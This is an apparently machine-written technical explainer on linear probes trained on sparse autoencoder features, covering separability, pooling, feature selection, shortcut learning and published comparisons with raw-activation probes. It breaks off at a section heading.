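# Linear probes on sparse autoencoder features: measuring class separability and finding shortcuts in datasets

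## What sparse features, linear probes and shortcuts are

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network, usually to test whether those numbers contain certain information about the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the same numbers as a long list of features, of which few are active at a time and many make sense to a human reader. Training the probe on these features instead of the raw numbers gives a classifier whose inputs a person can inspect one by one. Researchers can use it to measure how well two classes of texts or images separate inside the network, and to find out what separates them. Sometimes the difference is a shortcut, meaning it is only an accident of data collection. For example, every text in one class might end in a full stop while no text in the other does.

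### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The network's state at each layer and token is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called an activation. Image networks have activations too, with patches of the image in place of tokens.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction (a combination of neurons) instead of its own neuron. This works as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. If the hypothesis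 is right, interpreting an activation means finding the directions and working out which few of them add up to it.

An SAE learns to do both. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes a list of values z, usually much longer than x:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets some entries to zero. The common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The decoder therefore reconstructs the activation as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions. For a token in a Spanish code comment, the sum might be the offset, plus 4 times the Spanish feature's direction, plus 2.5 times the source-code feature's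 direction, with thousands of other features at zero.

Training needs no labels. It uses a large stock of activations from the network under study, whose own weights stay fixed, and it adjusts the SAE to lower a loss, averaged over that stock:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty that grows with the total activity of the features, and the constant λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to trade for sparsity. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) multiplies each zᵢ in the penalty by the length of its decoder column. Without that factor, training could shrink the feature values and lengthen the columns to match, lowering the penalty without making the list any sparser.

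The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of the features that stay active, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values for each input, setting the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that at equal sparsity and reconstruction error, TopK reconstructions did less damage to a language model's predictions than those of other designs. The number k can be small. For example, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes probes on an SAE with k = 64.

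The lists of features can be very long. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features for the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In these SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on a token on average, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. A classifier that uses only the features may miss information in the remaining variance, which is up to 35 percent of the total.

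Training doesn't name features, so a researcher reads the inputs on which a feature is largest and guesses what they have in common. For example, one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was largest on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists a second method, pushing the network along the feature's direction and observing what changes. With either method, the name is a guess about the feature's behaviour, and Lamsiyah and colleagues want it tested on unseen examples, including near misses that should leave the feature at zero.

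### Linear probes and class separability

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It takes a vector h from inside the network, computes a score s = w·h + b, and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the example belongs to the positive class. Training adjusts only the weights w and the offset b, while the network's own weights stay frozen. The classifier is a raw-activation probe if h is the activation x, and an SAE probe if h is all or part of the feature list z.

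Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They used them to measure how linearly separable the classes were at each layer, meaning how well a weighted sum of the layer's numbers could tell the classes apart. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, a probe on the input pixels misclassified 99 percent of validation images. The error fell at almost every layer and was 31 percent after the last block.

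That result reflects an improvement in the form of the information. No new information about the image enters after the input, so a later layer can only keep what an earlier one had or lose some of it. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a dump of the same image as hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but only the picture would let a person recognize the danger in time to escape. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible a distinction is to a linear classifier, and a poor result does not show that the information is missing.

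Class separability depends on the two sets of examples, their representation, and the kind of classifier. The same two classes can overlap in pixel space but be separable in a network's activations sixteen blocks later.

The standard score for a two-class probe is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, the interpretation used in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a probe for Spanish gives three Spanish passages the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two English passages 0.6 and 0.2. The Spanish passage scores higher in five of the six Spanish-English pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

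The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. This probe classifies three of the five passages correctly with a cut-off at 0.5 and four with a cut-off at 0.3, but its AUC is the same in both cases. This makes the AUC convenient for comparing probes, but a probe with a high AUC can still make many mistakes with a badly set cut-off.

Probes and SAEs were developed separately. Alain and Bengio worked on image networks. In May 2023, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use at most k neurons to detect more than 100 properties of text in seven language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With k = 1, such a probe picks out a single neuron. The middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for some properties, but in the early layers many properties were spread over small groups of neurons that also responded to unrelated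 things, which is the difficulty SAEs address. SAEs for language models followed that year, with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) in September and *Towards Monosemanticity* in October. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic combined probes and SAEs in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. In work they called preliminary, they trained classifiers for harmful questions about bioweapons on SAE features and used those features to look for accidental correlations in the training data. The method is still in use, and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) evaluates SAE probes alongside raw-activation probes.

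### Shortcuts and dataset bias

A cue is any property of the input, such as the language of a text, its length, its last character, or the background of a photograph. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but is not what the label is about, so a prediction that relies on it fails when the cue no longer matches the label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the word for the decision rule that relies on such a cue. "Spurious" means nearly the same thing, but according to *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), it more often refers to accidents of a badly built dataset, and "shortcut" to whatever a model easily comes to rely on.

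Dataset bias is a difference between the classes that comes from how people collected or made the data. It can arise even when they were careful. For example, most photographs of cows show grass because cows graze, and Geirhos and colleagues describe image classifiers that fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a controlled version of the cow problem, a dataset called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds were on water and 95 percent of the landbirds were on land. A rule that looked only at the background would be right on 95 percent of the training images. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land.

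The two kinds of bird and two backgrounds form four groups. A ResNet-50 trained on this set reached 97.3 percent average accuracy on test images, with the groups weighted by their share of the training set. Its accuracy on the worst group, called worst-group accuracy, was 60.0 percent. The average stays high because the groups that break the usual pairing of bird and background are so small. The network did not rely on the background alone, since it would then have scored close to zero wherever bird and background disagreed.

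In the text example, the pattern has no exceptions. Someone wants a classifier that tells code from prose, but all the code in the training data is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. "Is it code?" and "Is it Spanish?" then have the same answer for every training example, so collecting more examples of the same kind cannot favour one rule over the other. English code or Spanish prose would separate the two rules, but the dataset contains neither. The example comes from *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which reports experiments done partly with an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In those experiments, a language model fine-tuned on such data classified text by its language.

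The choice of negative examples can create the same problem less visibly. Gurnee and colleagues consider a probe that detects whether a name belongs to a politician. If the dataset holds only names of politicians and of other people, the probe may respond to anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens, very few of them concern people, so a probe that detects people in general will do nearly as well as one that detects politicians.

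Testing on a random split of the data does not reveal any of this, because the test split has the same bias. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all predicted the label, so a rule based on any of them would pass a test on similar images. The network passed such a test, but its accuracy dropped to chance on images in which position no longer predicted shape, which showed that it had learned position.

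### Three claims to keep apart

Suppose a probe on a frozen language model separates the Spanish code from the English prose with an AUC of 0.99. A probe that detected only code would score just as well, so the AUC does not establish that language predicts the label in the data, that the probe relies on language, or that the language model itself relies on it when it acts.

The claim about the data requires counting how often the cue occurs in each class. The claim about the probe requires testing the probe on examples where cue and label disagree, or removing the cue and measuring how the probe's scores change. The claim about the model requires intervening on the cue, or on the features that carry it, and showing that the model's own output changes, with controls for any damage the intervention itself causes.

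In much of the work on shortcuts, the classifier is the model, so claims about one are also claims about the other. Sagawa and colleagues trained the whole network on the biased photographs, so any influence of the background showed up in the network's own decisions. With a probe, the two claims are separate, because the language model was not trained on the labels and the biased dataset shaped only the probe's weights. If the probe gives weight to features for Spanish, the model may not use those features at all, or it may use them constantly to keep its next word in the right language, which has no bearing on whether the text is code.

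Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature that predicts whether a text is positive or negative need not be one the model uses to make its own prediction. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about features for deception, since a model can represent lying without lying. A probe doesn't change the network, so it can show that information is present at a layer but not what the later layers do with it.

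A dataset can also contain a bias that the probe does not use. If two classes differ in both language and final punctuation, a probe may reach a perfect score using language alone. The difference in punctuation is still a bias in the dataset, but removing the full stops would not change that probe's predictions.

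## Building the probe, and what sparse features cost in accuracy

To build an SAE probe, a researcher needs labelled examples, a model whose activations are accessible, and an SAE trained on one of that model's layers. The researcher runs the examples through the model and the SAE, reduces each example to a single list of feature values, keeps the features that differ most between the classes, and fits a logistic regression to them. Several choices in this process change the score, and one of them, how to combine feature values across a text's tokens, can make SAE features look better than they are.

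### Choosing a layer and an SAE

Middle layers usually work best. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the layers of two open models and found that raw-activation probes did best about halfway through each, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and, by a slim margin, at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B. In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for SAE probes, which were slightly more accurate at middle layers than at early or late ones.

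The best layer for a raw-activation probe may be a poor one for an SAE probe. Suppose a layer represents a concept only indirectly, through many features that each correlate weakly with it. A raw-activation probe can combine all of them, while an SAE probe limited to 16 features can use only some. A commenter raised this objection under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the Gemma and Llama study, which used one layer per model for every task. Another commenter agreed in principle but expected the effect to be small. Choosing the layer separately for each kind of probe, using validation data, avoids the problem.

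Researchers can often download an SAE instead of training one. Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, has SAEs of several widths (numbers of features) and sparsity levels for the same layer. A wider SAE is more likely to contain a feature that closely matches the label, but it may also split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so that a short list of features covers less of the class. Kantamneni and colleagues found that width made almost no difference, but that SAEs with more features active per token gave better probes, presumably because they rebuild the activation more accurately. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs gave slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

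The SAE's training data matter too. In their work on bioweapons questions, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a mix with extra biology text, which improved their classifiers on every test set except the one written by people. They also found that chat formatting has to match between the texts used to train the SAE and those used to train the probe. If the language model was trained with markers that show who is speaking, such as "Human" and "Assistant", both sets of texts should include the same markers. Otherwise, both should leave them out.

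### From many tokens to one vector

The SAE produces one list of feature values for every token, so a text of 200 tokens gives 200 lists. A logistic regression needs a single list per text, and reducing many lists to one is called pooling. Suppose a feature takes the values 0, 5, 0 and 1 on the four tokens of a text. Keeping only the last token gives a pooled value of 1, taking the maximum gives 5, the mean gives 1.5 and the sum gives 6.

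Using the last token is the simplest option. A typical language model processes text from left to right, so only the activation at the last token can draw on the whole text. But that activation also describes the last token itself. If one class of texts tends to end in a full stop, a punctuation feature will help separate the classes, as happened in one of the datasets Kantamneni and colleagues used.

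Max-pooling keeps each feature's highest value across the text. It suits a concept that may appear only once in a long message, such as a phone number. But it leaves many more features non-zero, about 100 times as many per prompt by the estimate of Bricken and colleagues, which gives the classifier more ways to overfit. In their tests, max-pooled features did better on prompts written by a language model, while last-token features did better on prompts written by people. They were unsure why but thought overfitting was a plausible explanation. A longer text also gives each feature more chances to activate, so the maximum can carry information about length.

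The mean removes most of the effect of text length, but it dilutes a single strong value in a long text almost to nothing. The sum preserves that value but grows with length. Gallifant and colleagues took the sum and then binarised it, replacing each total above 1 with a 1 and everything else with a 0. The resulting record of which features fired is easy to read and takes little space to store. In their tests, this worked about as well as the best alternative, which was to keep only the strongest features at each token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same threshold after max-pooling and got worse probes than without it. The results may differ because binarising a sum removes much of the influence of text length, while binarising a maximum mostly discards information about how strongly each feature fired.

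### Selecting features and fitting the classifier

The researcher should set aside a test set before comparing any features between the classes. An SAE has so many features that some will match the labels by chance. For example, a dataset might have 16 examples, eight in each class, and the SAE might have 131,072 features that each fire at random on half of all texts. The chance that a given feature fires on all eight examples of one class and none of the other is 2 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 32,768, so on average four features will separate the classes perfectly. If the researcher selects features using all 16 examples and only then holds some back for testing, these four will also separate the held-back examples, and a probe that uses them will get a perfect test score even though they match the labels only by chance.

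Cross-validation also needs a fresh selection of features in each round, based only on that round's training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leak of test information in their study. They used test scores to choose the SAEs and the number of features to keep, although they relied on trends across many datasets rather than the best setting for each one.

On the training examples, each feature i gets a score equal to the absolute difference between its class means:

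dᵢ = | (1/n₁) Σ zⱼᵢ over positive examples j − (1/n₀) Σ zⱼᵢ over negative examples j |

Here zⱼᵢ is the pooled value of feature i on example j, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative training examples. The probe keeps the k features with the largest scores. If a feature takes the values 4, 3, 0 and 5 on four spam messages and 0, 0, 1 and 0 on four ordinary ones, its means are 3 and 0.25, so its score is 2.75.

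This method is fast, needs no fitting, and works even with a handful of examples, but it is biased towards features with large values. A feature that equals 1 on every spam message and 0 on every ordinary one scores only 1, so it would rank below the feature in the example, even though only it separates the two classes perfectly. Because the method scores features one at a time, it can also fill the list with several features that respond to the same cue.

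Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used k = 16 and k = 128. On almost all their datasets the score kept rising as k grew from 1 to 512, so a larger k is better for accuracy. A smaller k is easier to interpret, because a person can read through 16 features in a few minutes, and with k = 1 the probe is a single feature, so it is obvious what the classifier responds to. Some researchers skip feature selection, and Gallifant and colleagues got their highest scores by giving the classifier every feature. On average across languages and layers, however, the 10 to 50 features with the largest mean differences scored higher than the full set, and their scores varied less.

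The last step is the logistic regression. With labels yⱼ of +1 or −1 and scores sⱼ = w·zⱼ + b, training minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ log(1 + e^(−yⱼsⱼ)) + α Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The first term is small when positive examples get high scores and negative examples get low ones. The second is an L1 penalty on the probe's weights, rather than on the SAE's features, and it sets many weights to exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty uses the squares of the weights, which shrinks large weights but rarely sets any to zero. Bricken and colleagues used L1 for SAE features, where a short list of nonzero weights is easier to read, and L2 for raw activations, where no single entry means much. A feature with zero weight under L1 may still be related to the label, because when two features carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other.

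The researcher chooses the strength α by fitting the probe with many values and comparing the results on examples left out of the fit. Kantamneni and colleagues tried values spanning ten orders of magnitude, and their validation method depended on the number of training examples. With more than 128, they held out a fifth for validation. With 13 to 128, they divided the examples into six parts and left out each part in turn. With 4 to 12, they left out two examples at a time. With three or fewer, they had too few to leave any out, so they chose α by the training score.

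Besides logistic regression, Bricken and colleagues fitted decision trees, which classify a prompt by a short series of questions. In the simplest tree, nearly all the questions amounted to checking whether a particular feature had fired, such as one for mentions of dangerous pathogens. The trees were less accurate than logistic regression, but trees trained on SAE features were more accurate than trees trained on raw activations.

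### A comparison on 113 datasets

To compare the accuracy of SAE probes and raw-activation probes, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 two-class datasets. The tasks include recognising spam, telling whether a historical figure was male, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing whether a headline appeared on the front page. The researchers ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated most of them on Llama-3.1-8B.

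The researchers compared the SAE probes with five baselines that used raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the directions of greatest variance (PCA regression), nearest neighbours, small neural networks, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. To imitate someone choosing a method for each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the SAE probes to the choices, picked again by validation AUC, and recorded the new test AUC. The second test AUC minus the first measures what the SAE probes add, and it can be negative. Suppose the best baseline scores 0.93 in validation and 0.92 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.94 and 0.91. The SAE probe is then chosen, and the test AUC falls by 0.01.

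With plenty of clean, balanced data, the researchers expected the SAE probes to lose, because an SAE discards some of the information in an activation. They did lose. The more interesting tests were four harder conditions in which a short list of meaningful features might make up for that loss:

- **Scarce data.** With only a few examples, a probe that has fewer relevant inputs to sort through might find the right ones sooner.
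- **Class imbalance.** When one class is rare, the same argument applies to the few examples of that class.
- **Label noise.** If some training labels are wrong, a probe restricted to meaningful features might be less able to fit the mistakes.
- **Covariate shift.** When the test inputs differ from the training inputs, for example in language, a feature for the concept itself might still work.

SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of the settings tested. The Llama experiments, which left out covariate shift, gave the same result. Under covariate shift, part of the problem was the features themselves. For example, a feature for "living room" did not respond to the phrase in French.

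The way methods were chosen might have hurt the SAE probes, since each extra candidate is another chance to pick one that did well in validation by luck. But SAE probes also did worse in a direct comparison of the best SAE probe with the best competitor on each dataset, under standard conditions. The same researchers had earlier tested about 60 datasets and reported that SAE probes did better with scarce data and noisy labels. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they had worked hard enough on the baselines.

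### How pooling changed the result

The clearest such disappearance involves pooling. Bricken and colleagues had found SAE probes slightly ahead on some datasets when they took the maximum of each feature over the text. To keep the comparison fair, they did the same with the raw activations. This makes sense for features, because each has its own meaning and its highest value shows how strongly that meaning appeared. The individual numbers in an activation probably have no such meaning, and taking the maximum of each one separately combines values from different tokens into a vector that may resemble no activation the model ever produced. A raw-activation probe trained on these vectors is therefore a weak baseline.

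Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger one, which learns how much attention to pay to each token. If xₜ is the activation at token t, the probe computes

s = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ), with aₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σᵤ e^(q·xᵤ)

The vector v gives each token a score, and the vector q determines the weight aₜ of that score in the total, with the weights adding up to 1. Training fits both vectors to the labels, so the probe can learn to put nearly all the weight on one token if it matters far more than the others, or to average across tokens if the evidence is spread out.

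When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of the datasets. The share rose to 19.6 percent when SAE probes could use max-pooled features while raw-activation probes were still limited to the last token. It fell to 8.7 percent when both kinds could use either the last token or pooling, with attention as the pooling method for raw activations. Most of the apparent gain had therefore arisen because only the SAE probes used the whole text. Attention pooling clearly improved some raw-activation probes, for example raising the AUC from 0.78 to 0.87 on a dataset about whether places in New York are in Manhattan.

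These percentages are based on few datasets. The paper describes a random sample of 60, but its results table lists 46, and the three rates correspond exactly to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The rise from 1 to 9 is large enough to take seriously, but different results on a few datasets would change how much of the gain remains against the better baseline. In all three cases, SAE probes win on a minority of the datasets.

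### Studies that favour SAE probes

Gallifant and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. They tested three versions of Gemma 2 on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules), harmful prompts, and toxic text in several languages. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's flagged examples that are positive with the share of all positives that it flags. In the multilingual tests, binarised SAE features scored between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations.

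However, the SAE features came from all the tokens, while the raw activations came from the last token only. The other baseline, TF-IDF, covers the whole text but uses only word counts, with more weight on rare words, and nothing from inside the model. The study supports summing and binarising as a good way to use SAE features, but without a raw-activation probe on the same tokens, we can't tell whether the SAE or the pooling produced the advantage.

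Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds personal data in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. The system labels each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. The SAE probes and raw-activation probes read the same token, so pooling cannot explain any difference between their results. To protect users, the developers trained every classifier on synthetic messages, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. The SAE probes caught more of the personal data than the raw-activation probes, and their performance fell less from synthetic to real messages. They also beat attention probes, which the developers had tuned extensively.

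This result is the best evidence here that sparse features can improve accuracy, but it compares tree-based probes rather than linear ones. The best SAE probe was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the best raw-activation probe used XGBoost. The comparison also included a random forest on raw activations. Decision trees split on one input at a time, which suits features with separate meanings much better than the entries of an activation. Bricken and colleagues also found that decision trees did better on SAE features than on raw activations, although logistic regression on either input was more accurate than the trees.

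Goodfire, an interpretability company, suggests other reasons for the difference from earlier studies. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been unusually large. The Japanese text may also matter, because in a separate test on the training distribution, SAE probes performed best on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone. The SAE was also narrower, with eight times as many features as the activation had dimensions, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. Goodfire expects wider SAEs to split features more finely and generalise less well from small training sets.

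A classifier can be accurate without either kind of probe. A DeBERTa model, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, found as many complete pieces of personal data as the SAE probe, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire argues that adding a probe takes little extra compute once a system already computes the activations, and that it leaves the existing probes unchanged. Both points also apply to raw-activation probes, but Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

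### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a search for a task on which SAEs would be useful. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental differences, and so would work better on new kinds of prompt.

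The training set had 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, and some requests that looked harmful included an instruction that made them innocuous, such as to count the words in the text. These additions made both kinds of request harder to classify. A second test set of 3,850 examples used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless instructions.

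Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on the second test set. A probe with a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but they were clearly worse on the second test set. The team tried pooling by taking the maximum over the text and by using fixed positions. The maximum generally worked best, and the marker at the end of the user's turn was about as good, so pooling does not explain the gap.

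The team suspected that the SAEs were the problem, because they had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the chat model. Further training on real chat data closed only about half the gap to the raw-activation probes. Adapting an existing SAE to chat data worked about as well as training one from scratch, so the team recommends adapting, which takes less compute.

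One part of the design favoured the raw-activation probes. Before the comparison, Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find formatting differences between the harmful and harmless data, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them. Without that cleaning, the raw-activation probes might have learned the formatting and done worse on new data. The team thinks it could have found the same problems without SAEs, given more time.

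After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority but kept using them to explore data and unexplained model behaviour. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team later came to prefer work it can test on today's models over trying to reverse-engineer them completely.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not give sparse probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tests the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few reasonable concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is. A member of the DeepMind side replied that a slightly worse SAE probe would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts, or that harmful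 intent is not a single concept in the model.

Marks would consider a test fairer if people chose which features the probe may use based on their understanding of those features. Such a test is closer to the purpose of finding shortcuts, where a readable probe can be useful even if another classifier scores higher.

### Can an SAE probe beat a raw-activation probe at all?

According to a common argument, a linear probe on SAE features cannot outperform one on the activation. An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks, and they usually contain less. If the SAE is essentially linear, a linear probe on its features can compute only a subset of the functions that a linear probe on the activation can.

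The point about information is correct, but the SAE is only half linear. Its decoder is linear, but its encoder contains the function σ, which sets some features to zero. The score of an SAE probe,

s = w·σ(W_enc x + b_enc) + b,

is therefore not a linear function of the activation x. In effect, the SAE probe is a small neural network whose first layer is already fixed.

Suppose that along some direction in the activations, English text sits at 0, Spanish at +2 and Korean at −2, and the task is to detect text that is not English. A linear probe on this direction must rank English between the other two, so its AUC is 0.5. But suppose an SAE has two features, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), where x is the position along this direction. The first is 1 on Spanish and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 on Korean and 0 otherwise. Their sum is 1 for both Spanish and Korean and 0 for English, so a linear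 probe on the SAE features reaches an AUC of 1.

The decoder's linearity also helps the SAE probe. A linear probe with weights u on the reconstruction computes u·x̂. Since x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec, this equals (W_decᵀu)·z plus a constant, so any linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the full feature list. With a perfect reconstruction, an SAE probe on all the features could match any raw-activation probe exactly, and could also represent classifiers that no raw-activation probe can. In practice it can be less accurate because the reconstruction is imperfect, the probe keeps only k features, or there is too little training data to find good weights for thousands of inputs.

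Smith and colleagues at DeepMind isolated the first of these causes by comparing linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction with linear probes trained on the original activations. Both kinds of probe had the same form and number of inputs, and neither was restricted to a few features, but the probes on the reconstruction were significantly worse on the second test set. The SAE had evidently lost some information that the probes on the original activations used to recognise harmful intent.

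To restore what the SAE's reconstruction misses, Bricken and colleagues subtracted the reconstruction from the activation, trained a separate classifier on this reconstruction error, and added its predictions to the SAE features as another input. This closed the gap where SAE features had done worse than raw activations. However, the classifier trained only on the error did about as well as those trained on the features or the activations. The researchers suggest that the L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly its features are active, so part of every active feature remains in the error. If so, the combined classifier's success does not show that the SAE lacked a feature for the concept.

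The non-linear encoder seems to bring little benefit on ordinary tasks. Three of the five methods compared in the 113-dataset study (nearest neighbours, XGBoost and neural networks) could also draw non-linear boundaries, yet logistic regression was most often the best of the five. Most of the distinctions in those datasets were apparently close to linear in the activations already, so an SAE probe has few chances to make up for the information the SAE fails to reconstruct. A raw-activation probe with suitable pooling is the better first choice for someone who only needs a classifier. Someone who wants to know what separates the classes can train both and use the difference in AUC to judge how much of the separation the sparse features miss.

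### Neurons as an alternative to SAE features

A probe can have readable inputs without an SAE if the model's own neurons are readable enough. Gurnee and colleagues built probes on neurons in 2023, before SAEs for language models were available. Bricken and colleagues considered neurons the likely next best choice for finding accidental correlations in text, but thought them less interpretable and less specific than SAE features. The neurons' values would replace the SAE's features, and the selection by mean difference and the logistic regression would work as before. Nobody would have to train an SAE, and the probe would lose nothing to an imperfect reconstruction. But the neurons of one layer hold only what that layer computes, while the activations in the studies above also carry what earlier layers have passed on. A neuron probe may therefore need inputs from several layers to match an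 SAE probe at one layer, which would give it a longer list of candidate features.

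## Judging what a separability score means

A high AUC on held-out examples shows that one kind of classifier, given one representation, can separate samples like those in the dataset. It does not show which cue the classifier uses or whether the network itself uses the information. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) examines both questions for probes that sorted problems by the kind of reasoning they called for: deductive, inductive or abductive (inferring the most likely explanation). Accuracy reached 100 percent at layer 32, where the three kinds formed separate clusters, but differences in task format explained the whole separation. The model's reasoning did not vary with the supposed mode, and causal experiments found no functional link between the clusters and its reasoning.

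A low score also applies only to the classifier that produced it. In *Sparsity-Probe*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2021) arranged two classes of points in spirals and in circles. A linear probe cannot completely separate these classes, although a smooth curve can.

### From distance to AUC

The same AUC can come from one feature that differs greatly between the classes or from many features that each differ slightly. To see why, suppose the probe's scores follow a Gaussian distribution in each class, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ. The class means are then d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ standard deviations apart.

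Now draw one positive and one negative example at random. The difference between their scores is also Gaussian, with mean μ₁ − μ₀. Its variance is σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀)/(σ√2)) = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A distance of 0.2 gives an AUC of 0.56, a distance of 1 gives 0.76, and a distance of 2 gives 0.92.

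A probe combines many features. Suppose the features are independent within each class, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the means of feature i differ by dᵢ. A probe with weights wᵢ then has a difference in mean score of Σ wᵢdᵢ and a standard deviation of √(Σ wᵢ²). The ratio of the two is largest when each weight is proportional to dᵢ, and in that case

d² = d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …

The squared distances add. With 100 features that each have a distance of 0.2, the total is d² = 100 × 0.04 = 4, so d = 2 and the AUC is about 0.92. Each feature alone has an AUC of only 0.56, and its histograms for the two classes would look almost the same. A probe can therefore score highly even when no single feature differs much between the classes. With only 16 of the 100 features, the AUC would be 0.71. Evidence spread across many features may be one reason scores kept rising with the number of features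 in the 113-dataset comparison.

SAE features are zero on most inputs, so their activations are far from Gaussian, and a single feature's AUC depends largely on how often it fires in each class. A weighted sum of many features is usually closer to Gaussian, so the formula works better for the probe's score than for any single feature.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. If every pair of the 100 features has a correlation of 0.1 within each class, the features partly repeat one another, and the total distance falls from 2 to 0.61 and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.67. Correlation can also help a probe. Suppose one feature has a distance of 1, and a second has the same mean in both classes but a correlation of 0.8 with the first within each class. By subtracting some of the second feature, the probe removes variation unrelated to the label, which raises the distance from 1 to 1.67 and the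 AUC from 0.76 to 0.88. A feature can therefore have a large weight in a probe without differing between the classes.

### Why training data often separate perfectly

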